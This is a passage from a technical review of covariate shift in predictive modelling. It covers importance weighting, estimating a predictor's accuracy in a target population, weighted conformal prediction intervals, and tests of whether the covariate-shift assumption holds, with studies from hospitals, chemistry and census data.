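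| Anxiety diagnosis | 0.63 (0.58–0.68) | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 0.77 (0.54–1.09) |
| Substance use disorder | 0.40 (0.38–0.43) | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 1.08 (0.82–1.43) |

Ten extra days in hospital are associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General but 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. An anxiety diagnosis is associated with lower odds at Massachusetts General but higher odds at McLean, and both hospitals have enough patients that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

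The coefficient for length of stay could change sign without conditional shift. Ren and colleagues suggest that the true relation with length of stay at Massachusetts General may be U-shaped. If all the hospitals shared that curve, a logistic regression with one coefficient for length of stay could find a negative slope where most stays are short and a positive slope where most are long. The model would then be misspecified under covariate shift, which is the situation weights are meant for. Weighting should therefore have helped, and the random forests, which can fit a curve, should have transferred better. Weighting didn't help much and the forests didn't transfer much better, so conditional shift more likely explains most of the loss. Ren and colleagues also favour this explanation, and suggest unrecorded illnesses and differences in how hospitals code diagnoses as causes.

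There was also little accuracy to transfer. At three of the four hospitals, even the hospital's own model had an AUC below 0.6. At Massachusetts General, the hospital's own random forest had an AUC of 0.736, and one trained at McLean did almost as well without weights. The researchers also capped every training sample at the size of the smallest hospital's, so the weighted models learned from about a thousand stays or fewer, and weighting could reduce the effective sample size further.

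### Chemical compounds

An older test came from drug discovery, where chemists often move to a new family of molecules while using models trained on the previous one. McGaughey, Walters and Goldman (2016), in *Understanding covariate shift in model performance*, took five datasets from a drug company and trained logistic regressions on the earliest 75% of compounds to predict properties of the rest, such as solubility. A domain classifier could tell the earlier compounds from the later ones very accurately. The researchers estimated weights with KLIEP. These weights varied widely but did not improve the predictions on any of the five datasets.

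McGaughey and colleagues also used a public dataset of more than 7,000 compounds tested against the enzyme beta secretase. They sorted the compounds into two clusters by chemical structure, trained on one and predicted the other. Accuracy was 82.95% with weights and 82.73% without, a difference well within the noise. The result surprised them because the populations were so easy to tell apart.

In the public test, the researchers assigned compounds to clusters by their covariates alone. The distribution of Y given X is therefore exactly the same in both clusters, as the covariate shift assumption requires. But no covariate pattern found in one cluster can occur in the other, which violates positivity and makes the true density ratio zero for every source compound. KLIEP produces usable weights only because it assumes that the ratio is smooth, and these weights favour compounds near the boundary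 between the clusters. Such compounds may be somewhat more informative about the other cluster, but they cannot replace compounds from it. A very accurate domain classifier therefore indicates both that weights are needed and that they may not work.

### Where weighting helped

According to a review by Ploddi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues tried weighting in a study of sepsis in hospital patients. They estimated the odds of belonging to the target population with penalised logistic regression and random forests, then used those odds as weights. Weighting consistently raised the AUC but did not always improve the Brier score, especially for complex models with many settings to tune.

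The table compares the studies on real data, including two from earlier sections.

| Study | Predictor | Effect of weighting in the target | Condition that may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, school tests | BART | Slightly worse in maths, clearly worse in reading | Flexible model, noisy weights, possible conditional shift |
| Zhang and colleagues, birth weights | Linear regression | Full weights worse, partial weights better | 20 covariates and at most 200 source rows |
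| Ren and colleagues, readmissions | Logistic regression, random forest | Little change, sometimes worse | Probable conditional shift |
| McGaughey and colleagues, compounds | Logistic regression | No difference | Little or no overlap |
| Elayan and colleagues, cardiac arrest | Logistic regression | Better calibration slope with a small target sample | Target outcomes available, partial overlap |
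| Gao and colleagues, sepsis | Several clinical models | Better ranking, mixed Brier scores | Not clear from the review |
| Jiao and colleagues, medical data and photographs | Neural network trained from scratch | Better accuracy | Weights based on a few learned features |

In both the Belgian study and the work of Jiao and colleagues, the number of variables used to compute the weights mattered, and the weights did better when they used only information related to the outcome. But even good weights help only when there is bias to correct. BART may have had little bias that the weights could remove, while the networks were trained from scratch, often on small datasets.

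Sample size explains at least part of the result for birth weights. The linear model had 20 covariates, so with 50 source rows it had fewer than three rows per coefficient even before weighting. By 200 rows, the disadvantage of full weighting had almost disappeared. The trend suggests that full weights would outperform equal weights in somewhat larger samples, though Zhang and colleagues did not test larger samples.

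The negative results mostly concern full weighting. Ren and colleagues and McGaughey and colleagues compared full weights with no weights, and Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues added only a fixed adjustment to the extreme weights. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, none of them used the data to choose an intermediate amount of weighting. Partial weighting might have slightly improved predictions of the Belgian maths scores, where full weights did less than one point worse than no weights. It is unlikely to have fixed the readmission models, because weighting cannot correct for an anxiety diagnosis meaning different things at two hospitals.

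## Estimating accuracy in the target population

The preceding studies scored their predictors using target outcomes. An analyst without target outcomes can still estimate a fixed predictor's accuracy in the target population by weighting its errors on source cases.

### Weighted validation error

The analyst sets aside some source rows as a validation set, runs the predictor f on them and averages the squared errors with inverse-odds weights. Steingrimsson and colleagues estimate the target mean squared error as

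(1/n_T) Σ [(1 − e(x_i))/e(x_i)] × (y_i − f(x_i))²

The sum is over the source validation rows, and n_T is the number of target rows pooled with them to estimate e(x). The inverse odds add up to about n_T, so dividing by n_T makes the weights sum to about 1.

The validation rows must be separate from the rows used to fit the predictor. The weighting identity holds for a fixed f, but fitting pulls f towards the training outcomes, so its errors on those rows are too small. Weighting makes this worse because the errors are most understated where training rows are few, which is also where the weights are large. Suppose an analyst fits a separate mean for each cell of the three-cell example, using 100 rows, five of them from cell C. Reusing those rows for validation would understate the source error by 6% of the noise variance and the target error by 27%. Steingrimsson and colleagues also estimate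 the weights twice, once on the training data for fitting and once on the test data for validation.

### Why a correct model still needs weights here

A correct model needs no weights in fitting, but its accuracy can still differ between populations. Suppose a predictor gives the exact mean outcome in every cell, and outcomes scatter around those means with a standard deviation of 1 in A, 2 in B and 4 in C. The expected squared errors are then 1, 4 and 16, and the two populations average them differently:

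source: 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 16 = 2.5

target: 0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.60 × 16 = 10.9

No refitting could lower the second figure, but an analyst who reported the first would be wrong by a factor of more than four.

With a binary outcome, the noise nearly always varies from person to person. If a person's true risk is p, even predicting p exactly gives an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 at a risk of 5% and 0.24 at 40%. A perfect risk model will therefore usually have a higher Brier score in a population where more people have risks near 50%.

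### Prediction error modifiers

Steingrimsson and colleagues define a prediction error modifier as a covariate Z for which the expected loss

E_S[L(Y, f(X)) | Z = z]

changes with z. The definition applies to a particular predictor and a particular loss, so age might modify the error of one risk score and not another.

Modifiers matter only if their distribution differs between the populations. If m(x) is the expected loss at x, the weighting identity gives

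R_T(f) − R_S(f) = E_S[r(X) m(X)] − E_S[m(X)] = Cov_S(r(X), m(X))

because r averages 1 over the source. Source accuracy carries over if the density ratio and the expected loss are uncorrelated. If cases that are more common in the target are also harder to predict, the target error is higher, and if they are easier, it is lower.

An analyst can look for modifiers without having target outcomes. This involves regressing the validation losses on the covariates, then comparing the distribution of each apparent modifier in the two samples. If none differs, the unweighted error is the better estimate because it is less noisy. If only a few differ, weights based on those few are enough, provided the remaining covariates don't help predict the loss once those few are known. The search is least reliable where source rows are scarce. With five validation rows from cell C, an analyst could easily miss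 a large rise in error among people over 70.

Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated a case with a strong modifier. The covariate X is uniform between 0 and 10 in the combined population, the mean outcome is 1 + X + 0.5X², and the noise has a standard deviation equal to X. The log-odds of belonging to the source are 1.5 − 0.3X, so high values of X are more common in the target. Each of 10,000 runs had 1,000 rows, half for training and half for testing. The table gives average mean squared errors for a correct model, which includes a squared term, and for a straight line.

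| Model and fit | True target error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unweighted fit | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Correct, weighted fit | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line, unweighted fit | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Straight line, weighted fit | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

The unweighted estimates are too low in every row. They also wrongly favour the unweighted straight line over the weighted one (34.5 against 43.6), although the weighted line does better in the target. The conditions favoured weighting because the model for the weights was correct and the true density ratio never exceeds 4.5, which leaves an effective sample size of 54% of the source rows.

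### Doubly robust estimates

The analyst can also estimate target accuracy without weights, by fitting a model ĥ(x) of the expected loss to source validation rows and averaging its predictions over the target covariates. Morrison and colleagues call this the conditional loss estimator. They combine it with weighting in a doubly robust estimator:

(1/n_T) [Σ_target ĥ(x_j) + Σ_source w(x_i) (L_i − ĥ(x_i))]

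Here w(x) is the inverse-odds weight and L_i is the observed loss on source row i. The second sum uses the source rows to correct mistakes in the loss model.

Suppose the loss model predicts an error rate of 13.5% in every cell of the three-cell example, where the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. With correct weights, the correction is 0.10 × (−3.5) + 0.30 × 6.5 + 0.60 × 16.5 = 11.5 points, which brings the estimate to the true 25%. If the loss model is right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average zero in every cell and the estimate is again 25%. If the loss model predicts 13.5% everywhere and the weights come from the underconfident classifier described earlier, the estimate is 18.7%, the same as those weights give on their own.

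In large samples, the bias is

E_S[(ŵ(X) − r(X)) × (m(X) − ĥ(X))]

where ŵ is the estimated density ratio. The bias is zero if either factor is zero, and it is small if both are small. This is why the estimator works well with machine learning, whose errors often shrink too slowly for valid confidence intervals from weighting alone. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), and the usual intervals are valid.

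Morrison and colleagues checked this in simulations with ten covariates and 1,000 rows. The wrong models left out squared terms. The table shows the bias as a percentage of the true Brier score. The unweighted source estimate was 12% too low.

| | Weighting | Conditional loss | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Weights wrong | −2.9 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Loss model wrong | 0.07 | −9.4 | −0.15 |
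| Both wrong | −2.9 | −9.4 | −6.4 |

When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was worse than plain weighting. Using flexible models is safer than relying on one of two simple models being correct. With smooth curves for every covariate in both models, the bias was 1.1%.

In the lung-cancer case, the estimated Brier score for eligible American adults was 0.052 by weighting (standard error 0.0075), 0.049 by the conditional loss model (0.0049) and 0.049 by the doubly robust method (0.0067). All were well above the estimate from the trial alone. The higher scores make sense because eligible adults were more often current smokers than the trial's participants (62% against 48%), and higher risks bring larger Brier losses. Checking these estimates would require following the survey's participants, so Morrison and colleagues also divided the trial's participants into an artificial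 source and target, and predicted whether the first scan would be positive. The target Brier score was 0.179. The unweighted estimate was too high by 0.019, while the other three were within 0.0015.

When some source outcomes are missing, Ulichney and Coston multiply the density ratio by 1/π_S(x), where π_S(x) is the probability that a source patient with covariates x has a recorded outcome. If doctors test only half of the patients in cell C, each tested patient's weight rises from 12 to 24. In hospital data, their doubly robust version followed the true target risk more closely than methods that corrected only for covariate shift or only for missing outcomes.

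### Discrimination and calibration

Because the AUC compares pairs of people, each pair's weight is the product of its two members' weights. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) proposed three estimators of the target AUC in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives outcome-model, weighting and doubly robust estimators for sensitivity and specificity as well.

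These measures can change a lot even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose the true risks in A, B and C are 5%, 20% and 40%, and the model predicts them exactly. Its AUC is 0.72 in the source and 0.65 in the target, where most people are in one cell and so have the same score. A rule that flags everyone with a risk of at least 20% catches 67% of cases in the source and 98% in the target, but its false-positive rate rises from 26% to 86%. The cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity moves from 20% to 40%, so a cut-off chosen on source data may suit the target poorly.

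Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcome rates, carries over to the target if the predictor gives the true risk at every x, but not in general. For example, a model that predicts the source average of 10.5% for everyone is calibrated in the source, but its predictions are far too low in the target, where the average is 30.5%. To estimate calibration in the target, the analyst groups validation rows by predicted risk and compares the weighted average prediction with the weighted outcome rate in each group.

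*Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that reweighted accuracy measures can perform poorly when the density ratio model used to compute the weights fits badly.

### Overlap weights and people with no source counterparts

Overlap weights give a stable estimate of accuracy in the overlap population. In the three-cell example, the estimated error rate is 18.5%, and a user who took it for the target's error rate would underestimate the number of mistakes by about a quarter. The same problem affects adversarial validation, a method from credit scoring. According to Ploddi and colleagues, its developers estimate each source row's probability of belonging to the target, then either validate on the rows with the highest probabilities or use the probabilities as sample weights. That probability is the overlap weight, so weighting by it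 favours the model that is best for the overlap population.

Weighting cannot provide information about target members who have no counterparts in the source. If the source had no one in cell C, which holds 60% of the target, the analyst would have no outcomes for that cell, and the overall error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 67%. A doubly robust estimator would still produce a single number, but for cell C it would rely entirely on the loss model's extrapolation, with no source rows to correct it. It is better to report the error rate for the part of the target that the source covers, and the size of that part. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues suggest restricting the predictions themselves to regions with adequate overlap.

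### Prediction intervals under covariate shift

An average error rate gives no range for a particular patient's outcome. Conformal prediction turns any predictor into one that gives ranges, using its errors on held-out cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, added importance weights to it. For 90% intervals, the quicker version of their method works as follows:

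1. Fit the predictor f on one part of the source data.
2. Compute the absolute error |y_i − f(x_i)| on each remaining row, and give it the weight r(x_i).
3. For a new target case at x, add an infinite error with the weight r(x).
4. Find the smallest q such that errors of at most q have at least 90% of the total weight.
5. Report the interval f(x) ± q.

The infinite error stands for the new case's own error, which is unknown. If the density ratio is known, these intervals contain the outcome for at least 90% of target cases on average, even if f is a poor model.

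The interval becomes infinitely wide when the new case has more than 10% of the total weight:

r(x) / (Σ r(x_i) + r(x)) > 0.1

In the three-cell example, with weights that average 1, the 90% interval is infinite for everyone over 70 if there are fewer than 108 calibration rows. For 95% intervals, the threshold is 228 rows. Without covariate shift, nine rows are enough for a finite 90% interval.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using resampling to create a covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Their coverage varied more between splits than coverage without a shift, by about as much as the smaller effective sample size would predict. By the same calculation, coverage in the three-cell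 example with 1,000 calibration rows would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 without a shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that the shift makes some extra variation of this kind unavoidable.

Reducing coverage error takes more data if the density ratio has an infinite second moment. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that when the probability of a ratio above t falls roughly as t^(−1.5), the coverage error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/3). At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

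Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, cap the ratio at B while estimating it, and aim for a higher coverage level to compensate. The share of the target's weight that the cap removes is

1 − E_S[min(r(X), B)]

which the analyst can estimate from the capped weights. In the three-cell example, a cap of 11 removes 5%, so aiming for about 95% coverage is enough to guarantee 90%, apart from sampling error. A cap of 5 removes 35%. No finite interval can then guarantee 90% coverage, because the removed share is larger than the 10% of cases that the intervals may miss.

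Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tried weighted conformal prediction on intensive-care records from pairs of American hospitals. For deaths and diagnoses, the method gives a set of possible labels instead of an interval. The table shows how often coverage fell below 90% at the new hospital and the average size of the sets or intervals.

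| Task | Failures, unweighted | Failures, weighted | Size, unweighted | Size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (2 labels) | 63% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Diagnoses (8 labels) | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining days in intensive care | 60% | 10% | 7.9 | 33.97 |

Weighting restored coverage in most cases, but often by making the predictions uninformative. The prediction sets contained an average of 1.64 of the two possible labels, so for at least 64% of patients the set included both death and survival. An interval 34 days wide is of little use for planning beds. The hospitals differed greatly (domain classifiers had an average AUC of 0.94), so a few source patients probably had most of the weight. Tuwani and Beam point out that a very wide set can still be a useful signal to withhold the prediction.

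They also take the low failure rates as evidence that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals. This is weak evidence because the sets are so wide. A set that contains both death and survival always covers the outcome, even if patients with the same covariates die twice as often at the new hospital.

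## Checking the covariate-shift assumption

Good coverage is a poor check on the covariate-shift assumption, and so are most of the diagnostics that analysts report alongside their weights. This is partly because analysts tend to conflate three questions that need different data.

| Question | Data needed | Usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| Does the distribution of X differ? | Covariates from both populations | Domain classifier |
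| Do the populations overlap enough? | Covariates from both populations | Overlap scores, distances to source rows |
| Is the distribution of Y given X the same? | Covariates and outcomes from both populations | Comparison of errors, tests of equal conditional distributions |

The covariate-shift assumption is that the distribution of Y given X is the same in both populations. Overlap is a separate condition, but we should check it first because we can compare Y given X only at covariate values that occur in both populations. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) likewise calls the usual measure of a shift in Y given X ill-defined when one population has covariate values that the other lacks.

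### Whether X differs

A classifier two-sample test uses the same kind of domain classifier that supplies the weights. The analyst trains it on part of the pooled table and measures how well it tells source rows from target rows in the rest. If X has the same distribution in both populations, no classifier should be expected to beat chance on the held-out rows. With 500 held-out rows from each population, chance accuracy is 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. In the three-cell example, the best possible classifier is right 80% of the time.

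Accuracy is misleading when the samples differ in size. In the lung-cancer case, a classifier that assigns everyone to the trial is right 99.3% of the time. The AUC does not have this problem. To get a p-value for the AUC, the analyst shuffles the source and target labels and retrains the classifier a few hundred times, then counts how often the shuffled AUC is at least as high as the real one.

A significant test result shows that X differs between the populations, which covariate shift allows, so it is no evidence for or against the assumption. It is also a poor measure of how much X differs, since a trivial difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was small or the classifier weak. Even if X has the same distribution in both populations, the distribution of Y given X may differ. For example, two hospitals whose patients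 have the same distribution of X can have different death rates because one treats them better. The density ratio is then 1 for every patient, so weighting has no effect.

### Whether the populations overlap

The standard plot shows two histograms of the overlap score e(x), one for source rows and one for target rows. Poor overlap shows up near zero, where target rows have few source counterparts. In the three-cell example with 1,000 rows in each sample, 600 target rows and only 50 source rows have scores below 0.1. A cluster of source rows near 1 is harmless, even if no target rows have similar scores.

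The distance from each target row to its nearest source row, with the covariates on a common scale, is also worth measuring, because a score near zero does not show it. The analyst can compare these distances with those from source rows to their own nearest source neighbours. If 99% of source rows but only 80% of target rows have a source neighbour within some distance, roughly a fifth of the target rows lack a close counterpart. With dozens of covariates, almost every row is far from every other, so this comparison works best with the few covariates that matter most for the outcome.

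A single irrelevant variable can cause near-perfect separation in either check. With age alone, the domain classifier's AUC is 0.87, and adding the laboratory machine from the earlier example raises it to 0.98. An analyst can find such variables by leaving each one out in turn and seeing how far the AUC falls. The analyst can then check in the source data whether the variable helps predict the outcome given the other covariates. If it doesn't, and covariate shift holds with the variable included, then covariate shift also holds without it, and the analyst can drop the variable.

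We cannot check whether a variable matters if it never varies in the source data. The heart-failure dataset is all male, so perfect separation by sex counts as a real failure of overlap unless someone can argue on medical grounds that sex does not matter.

### Why covariates alone cannot test the assumption

Suppose the outcome is binary, and its risk in the source is 5%, 20% and 40% in cells A, B and C. Here are two worlds with the same source and the same mix of covariates in the target:

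| Cell | Risk in the source, both worlds | Risk in the target, world 1 | Risk in the target, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Whole population | 10.5% | 30.5% | 12.5% |

Covariate shift holds in world 1. In world 2 it fails, perhaps because people over 70 in the target take a preventive drug. The analyst has labelled source rows and unlabelled target rows, and the probability of any such dataset is

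Π p_S(x_i) p_S(y_i | x_i) × Π p_T(x_j)

where i runs over the source rows and j over the target rows. The worlds differ only in p_T(y | x), which does not appear in this expression. Both worlds therefore produce every possible dataset with the same probability. A test that wrongly rejects covariate shift in 5% of datasets from world 1 will reject it in exactly 5% of datasets from world 2, however much data the analyst collects. The argument does not depend on these numbers. It works for any source, any target covariates and any change in Y given X. Balance checks on the weights can't help either, because they too come out the same in both worlds.

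Qiu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*, faced this problem when adapting a rule for detecting prostate cancer to a new population. They wanted weights that correct for a change in Y given X as well as in X, but note that the weights for Y given X cannot be estimated without labelled target data. They therefore assume that the change in Y given X shifts everyone's risk by the same amount on a common scale, and they calculate that amount from the target population's overall cancer rate.

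An overall outcome rate is often available from a registry or a published report, and it can sometimes refute covariate shift by itself. In world 2, weighting the source outcomes gives a predicted rate of 30.5%, but the actual rate is 12.5%. With 1,000 source rows, the gap is about four standard errors. But the overall rate cannot show where the change occurred. Shifting the risks in all three cells by the same amount on the logistic scale to match 12.5% gives 1.6%, 7.1% and 17.0%, all of which are wrong. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the unlabelled target sample cannot confirm their model either, and that the case for its plausibility must rest mainly on subject knowledge.

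### Comparing predicted and observed error

An analyst can check the covariate-shift assumption with outcomes for even a modest number of target cases, provided that the analyst picks those cases at random. Results that exist only because a doctor ordered a test are unsuitable, because doctors don't choose whom to test at random.

The simplest use of the labels is to compare the predictor's error on them with the error that weighting predicted. Suppose weighting predicts an error rate of p₀ = 20% and the true rate is p₁ = 25%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of target labels needed is

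n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

or about 530. A rise of 10 points would take about 140 labels, and a rise of 2.5 points about 2,100.

The formula overstates the power because it treats the prediction of 20% as exact. If the prediction has a standard error of 4 points, as the weighted estimate does in the three-cell example with 1,000 source rows, the power with 530 labels drops from 80% to about 20%. Unlimited target labels would raise the power only to 24%, because most of the noise comes from the few source rows with large weights. Even then, the comparison could reliably detect only rises of about 11 points or more.

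A mismatch between the predicted and actual average error rates does not prove that Y given X has changed, because bad weights would also produce one. The averages can also match when Y given X has changed. In the three-cell example, the predicted error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, for an average of 25% in the target. If the actual rates there were 10%, 34% and 23%, the average would still be 25%, even though the predictor did much worse than expected on people aged 50 to 69. Comparing the rates within each cell would reveal this, but it requires enough labels in each one.

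An analyst can compare the whole distribution of errors instead of the average. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* proposes a weighted version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is based on the largest gap between the weighted cumulative distribution of errors in the source and the unweighted one in the labelled target sample. With enough data the test detects any difference between these distributions, but again it cannot distinguish wrong weights from a change in Y given X. It also misses changes that leave the overall distribution of errors the same. When a prediction is either right or wrong, the error rate determines that distribution, so this test would not flag the cancelling example either.

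### Testing whether membership predicts the outcome

With labels from both populations, the analyst can test directly whether population membership still predicts Y once X is known. This involves pooling the labelled rows and fitting a regression such as

logit P(Y = 1 | X, D) = β₀ + βᵀX + D(γ₀ + γᵀX)

where D is 1 for source rows and 0 for target rows. If the regression has the right form, covariate shift makes γ₀ and every element of γ zero.

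If the regression has the wrong form, the test can reject even when the covariate-shift assumption holds. In the earlier example, the mean outcome is x² in both populations, so the assumption holds exactly. But a straight line fitted to the data has a slope of 1.5 in the source and 2.3 in the target, so a linear regression would show a strong interaction between D and X. It is safer to train a flexible model with and without D and compare the losses on held-out rows. Using held-out rows guards against overfitting, but if the model still misses the curve, including D could reduce the loss even when the assumption holds.

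Researchers have looked for tests that do not depend on choosing a regression. An ordinary test of whether two samples have the same distribution of (X, Y) won't work, because it may reject solely because the covariates differ (*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, 2026). *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) shows that testing whether two conditional distributions are equal is as hard as testing conditional independence. Shah and Peters had already proved that, with continuous covariates, a conditional independence test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible distribution has no real power against any alternative.

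Any useful test of whether two populations have the same conditional distribution of y given x must assume something, such as that the relation between x and y is smooth or that the density ratio is easy to estimate. No two rows have exactly the same x, so without such an assumption, an apparent difference between the populations could always be a single shared relation that changes sharply between neighbouring points. A general recipe can turn any test of conditional independence into a test of equal conditional distributions, so analysts can choose the assumption that suits their data.

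### Hu and Lei's conformal test

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, base their test on the ranks of target cases among weighted source cases. It needs labelled rows from both populations and works as follows:

1. Split each sample in two. On the first parts, train one domain classifier on X and another on X and Y together.
2. Use the first classifier to estimate the density ratio r(x). Combine the two to estimate V(x, y) = p_S(y | x)/p_T(y | x), which is high for outcomes more typical of the source than of the target.
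3. Take K labelled target rows from the second part, and match each with its own batch of m source rows.
4. In each batch, find the share of the total weight r(x) that belongs to rows with a lower V than the target row. The target row itself counts in the total, and ties are broken at random. Call the result U.
5. Average the K values of U. Reject covariate shift at the 5% level if √(12K) × (½ − average) is above 1.645.

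Under covariate shift the weighted source rows and the target row are interchangeable, so U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages ½. If the distribution of Y given X differs between source and target, target rows tend to have low values of V, and the average falls below ½. In world 2 above, with very large batches and perfect classifiers, the average would be 0.37.

Hu and Lei suggest setting K to about n/log n, where n is the number of target labels. With 1,000 labels, K is about 145 and the test rejects if the average is below 0.46. They found batches of 10 reasonable in practice, but small batches can work poorly when overlap is weak. In the three-cell example, 60% of batches of 10 would contain nobody from cell C. A target row from that cell would then hold most of the weight in its batch, and its rank would be mostly random.

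The false-alarm rate depends on the accuracy of r(x) but not on that of V, since a poor estimate of V only reduces power. In four simulated settings, each repeated 1,000 times, weights from a neural network or from logistic regression with squared terms kept false alarms near 5% at moderate sample sizes. When plain logistic regression had the right form, it did so even in small samples. Random forest weights were too inaccurate to do so in any setting. So a rejection from this test, like a mismatch in average error, may be due to inaccurate weights rather than a failure of the covariate-shift assumption.

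Later tests are designed to rely less on the density ratio. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) keeps the structure of Hu and Lei's test but weights source rows by how close they are to the target row. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) uses models that simulate outcomes for given covariates, and notes that covariate shift causes problems for earlier methods where one population is common and the other sparse. No method can make up for the shortage of data there. With 50 source rows in cell C and a 30% error rate, the source rate has a standard error of 6.5 points, so even with unlimited target labels, a test could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

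### Indirect evidence

Without target labels, an analyst can still look for evidence that the assumption is reasonable, for example by using a proxy. This is an outcome similar to the missing one and recorded in both populations, like the maths and reading scores in the Belgian study. If the proxy's distribution given X differs between the populations, the analyst has good reason to doubt the assumption for the real outcome. If it does not differ, that supports the assumption less strongly, because a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 still leaves 36% of the variance in the real outcome unexplained, and two regions could teach maths in the same way but personal finance quite differently.

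Past shifts provide another kind of evidence. A hospital with several years of outcomes can treat an early year as the source and a later one as the target, then apply any of the tests above. If the distribution of Y given X stayed the same through several changes in the mix of patients, it is more likely to stay the same through the next, though that change may be of a new kind. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American online retailer that used a model to predict which customers would leave. The model did much worse on customers who joined after a marketing campaign, but the company learned this only months later, when it could see who had left. It could not have learned what the campaign would change by running tests on earlier customers.

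A causal diagram helps an analyst reason about why the populations differ. It has an arrow from each cause to its effects and a node S for whatever determines whether a case enters the source. Covariate shift holds if conditioning on X blocks every path between S and Y. Suppose older people volunteer less for the source and healthier people volunteer more. If X includes age but not health, the path through age is blocked but the path through health stays open. A direct arrow from S to Y, which could represent better treatment in the target, stays open whatever X contains.

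Dockès and colleagues give the example of a million-dollar contest in 2017 to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the data were smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia. In an ordinary hospital, another disease could leave marks on a scan that the winning model would misclassify as cancer. Recent pneumonia affects both who enters the data and what the scan looks like, so the chance of cancer given the scan can differ between the contest and the hospital. Adding pneumonia to X would replace this failure of covariate shift with a failure of positivity, because the source has no patients who had it recently.

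A diagram is only as reliable as the knowledge used to draw it. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that there is no arrow between S and Y. Diagrams are most useful for finding a variable to measure or a reason to distrust the covariate-shift assumption before anyone relies on it.

### How often the assumption holds

The covariate-shift assumption has often failed where researchers had outcomes from both populations and could check it. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on American census and traffic data and applied to another place or time. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the distribution of X and a part due to changes in the distribution of Y given X. Changes in Y given X accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 source–target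 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. (Their introduction gives 80%.) The table shows seven examples.

| Source and target | Prediction task | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moving home | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
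| California to Oregon | Traffic accidents | 21.6 | 60% |
| 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger to older Californians | Income | 11.2 | 0% |

The shift in the last row comes from sampling Californians according to age, so Y given X was the same by design. The 0% is therefore a check that the method works, not an example of a natural shift that satisfies the assumption.

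Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause the conditional shift in tabular data. For example, local economic conditions affect who earns over $50,000, but a census form does not record them. An image, by contrast, usually contains most of what is needed to label it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues report the same contrast between tables and images in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. Conditional shift was more prevalent in the 7,650 source–target pairs they analysed from three tabular datasets, whereas covariate shift is more dominant in images. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, is an expanded version of the 2023 study, last revised in 2025. It covers eight datasets and again finds that conditional shift is the most prevalent.

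The 87% figure comes from pairs with large losses, so it shows what usually causes a serious failure, not how often the assumption is close enough to true. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in each of five widely used datasets and tested them on the smallest. The models made only slightly more errors than the best model for the smallest group. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that Y given X was largely the same in both groups.

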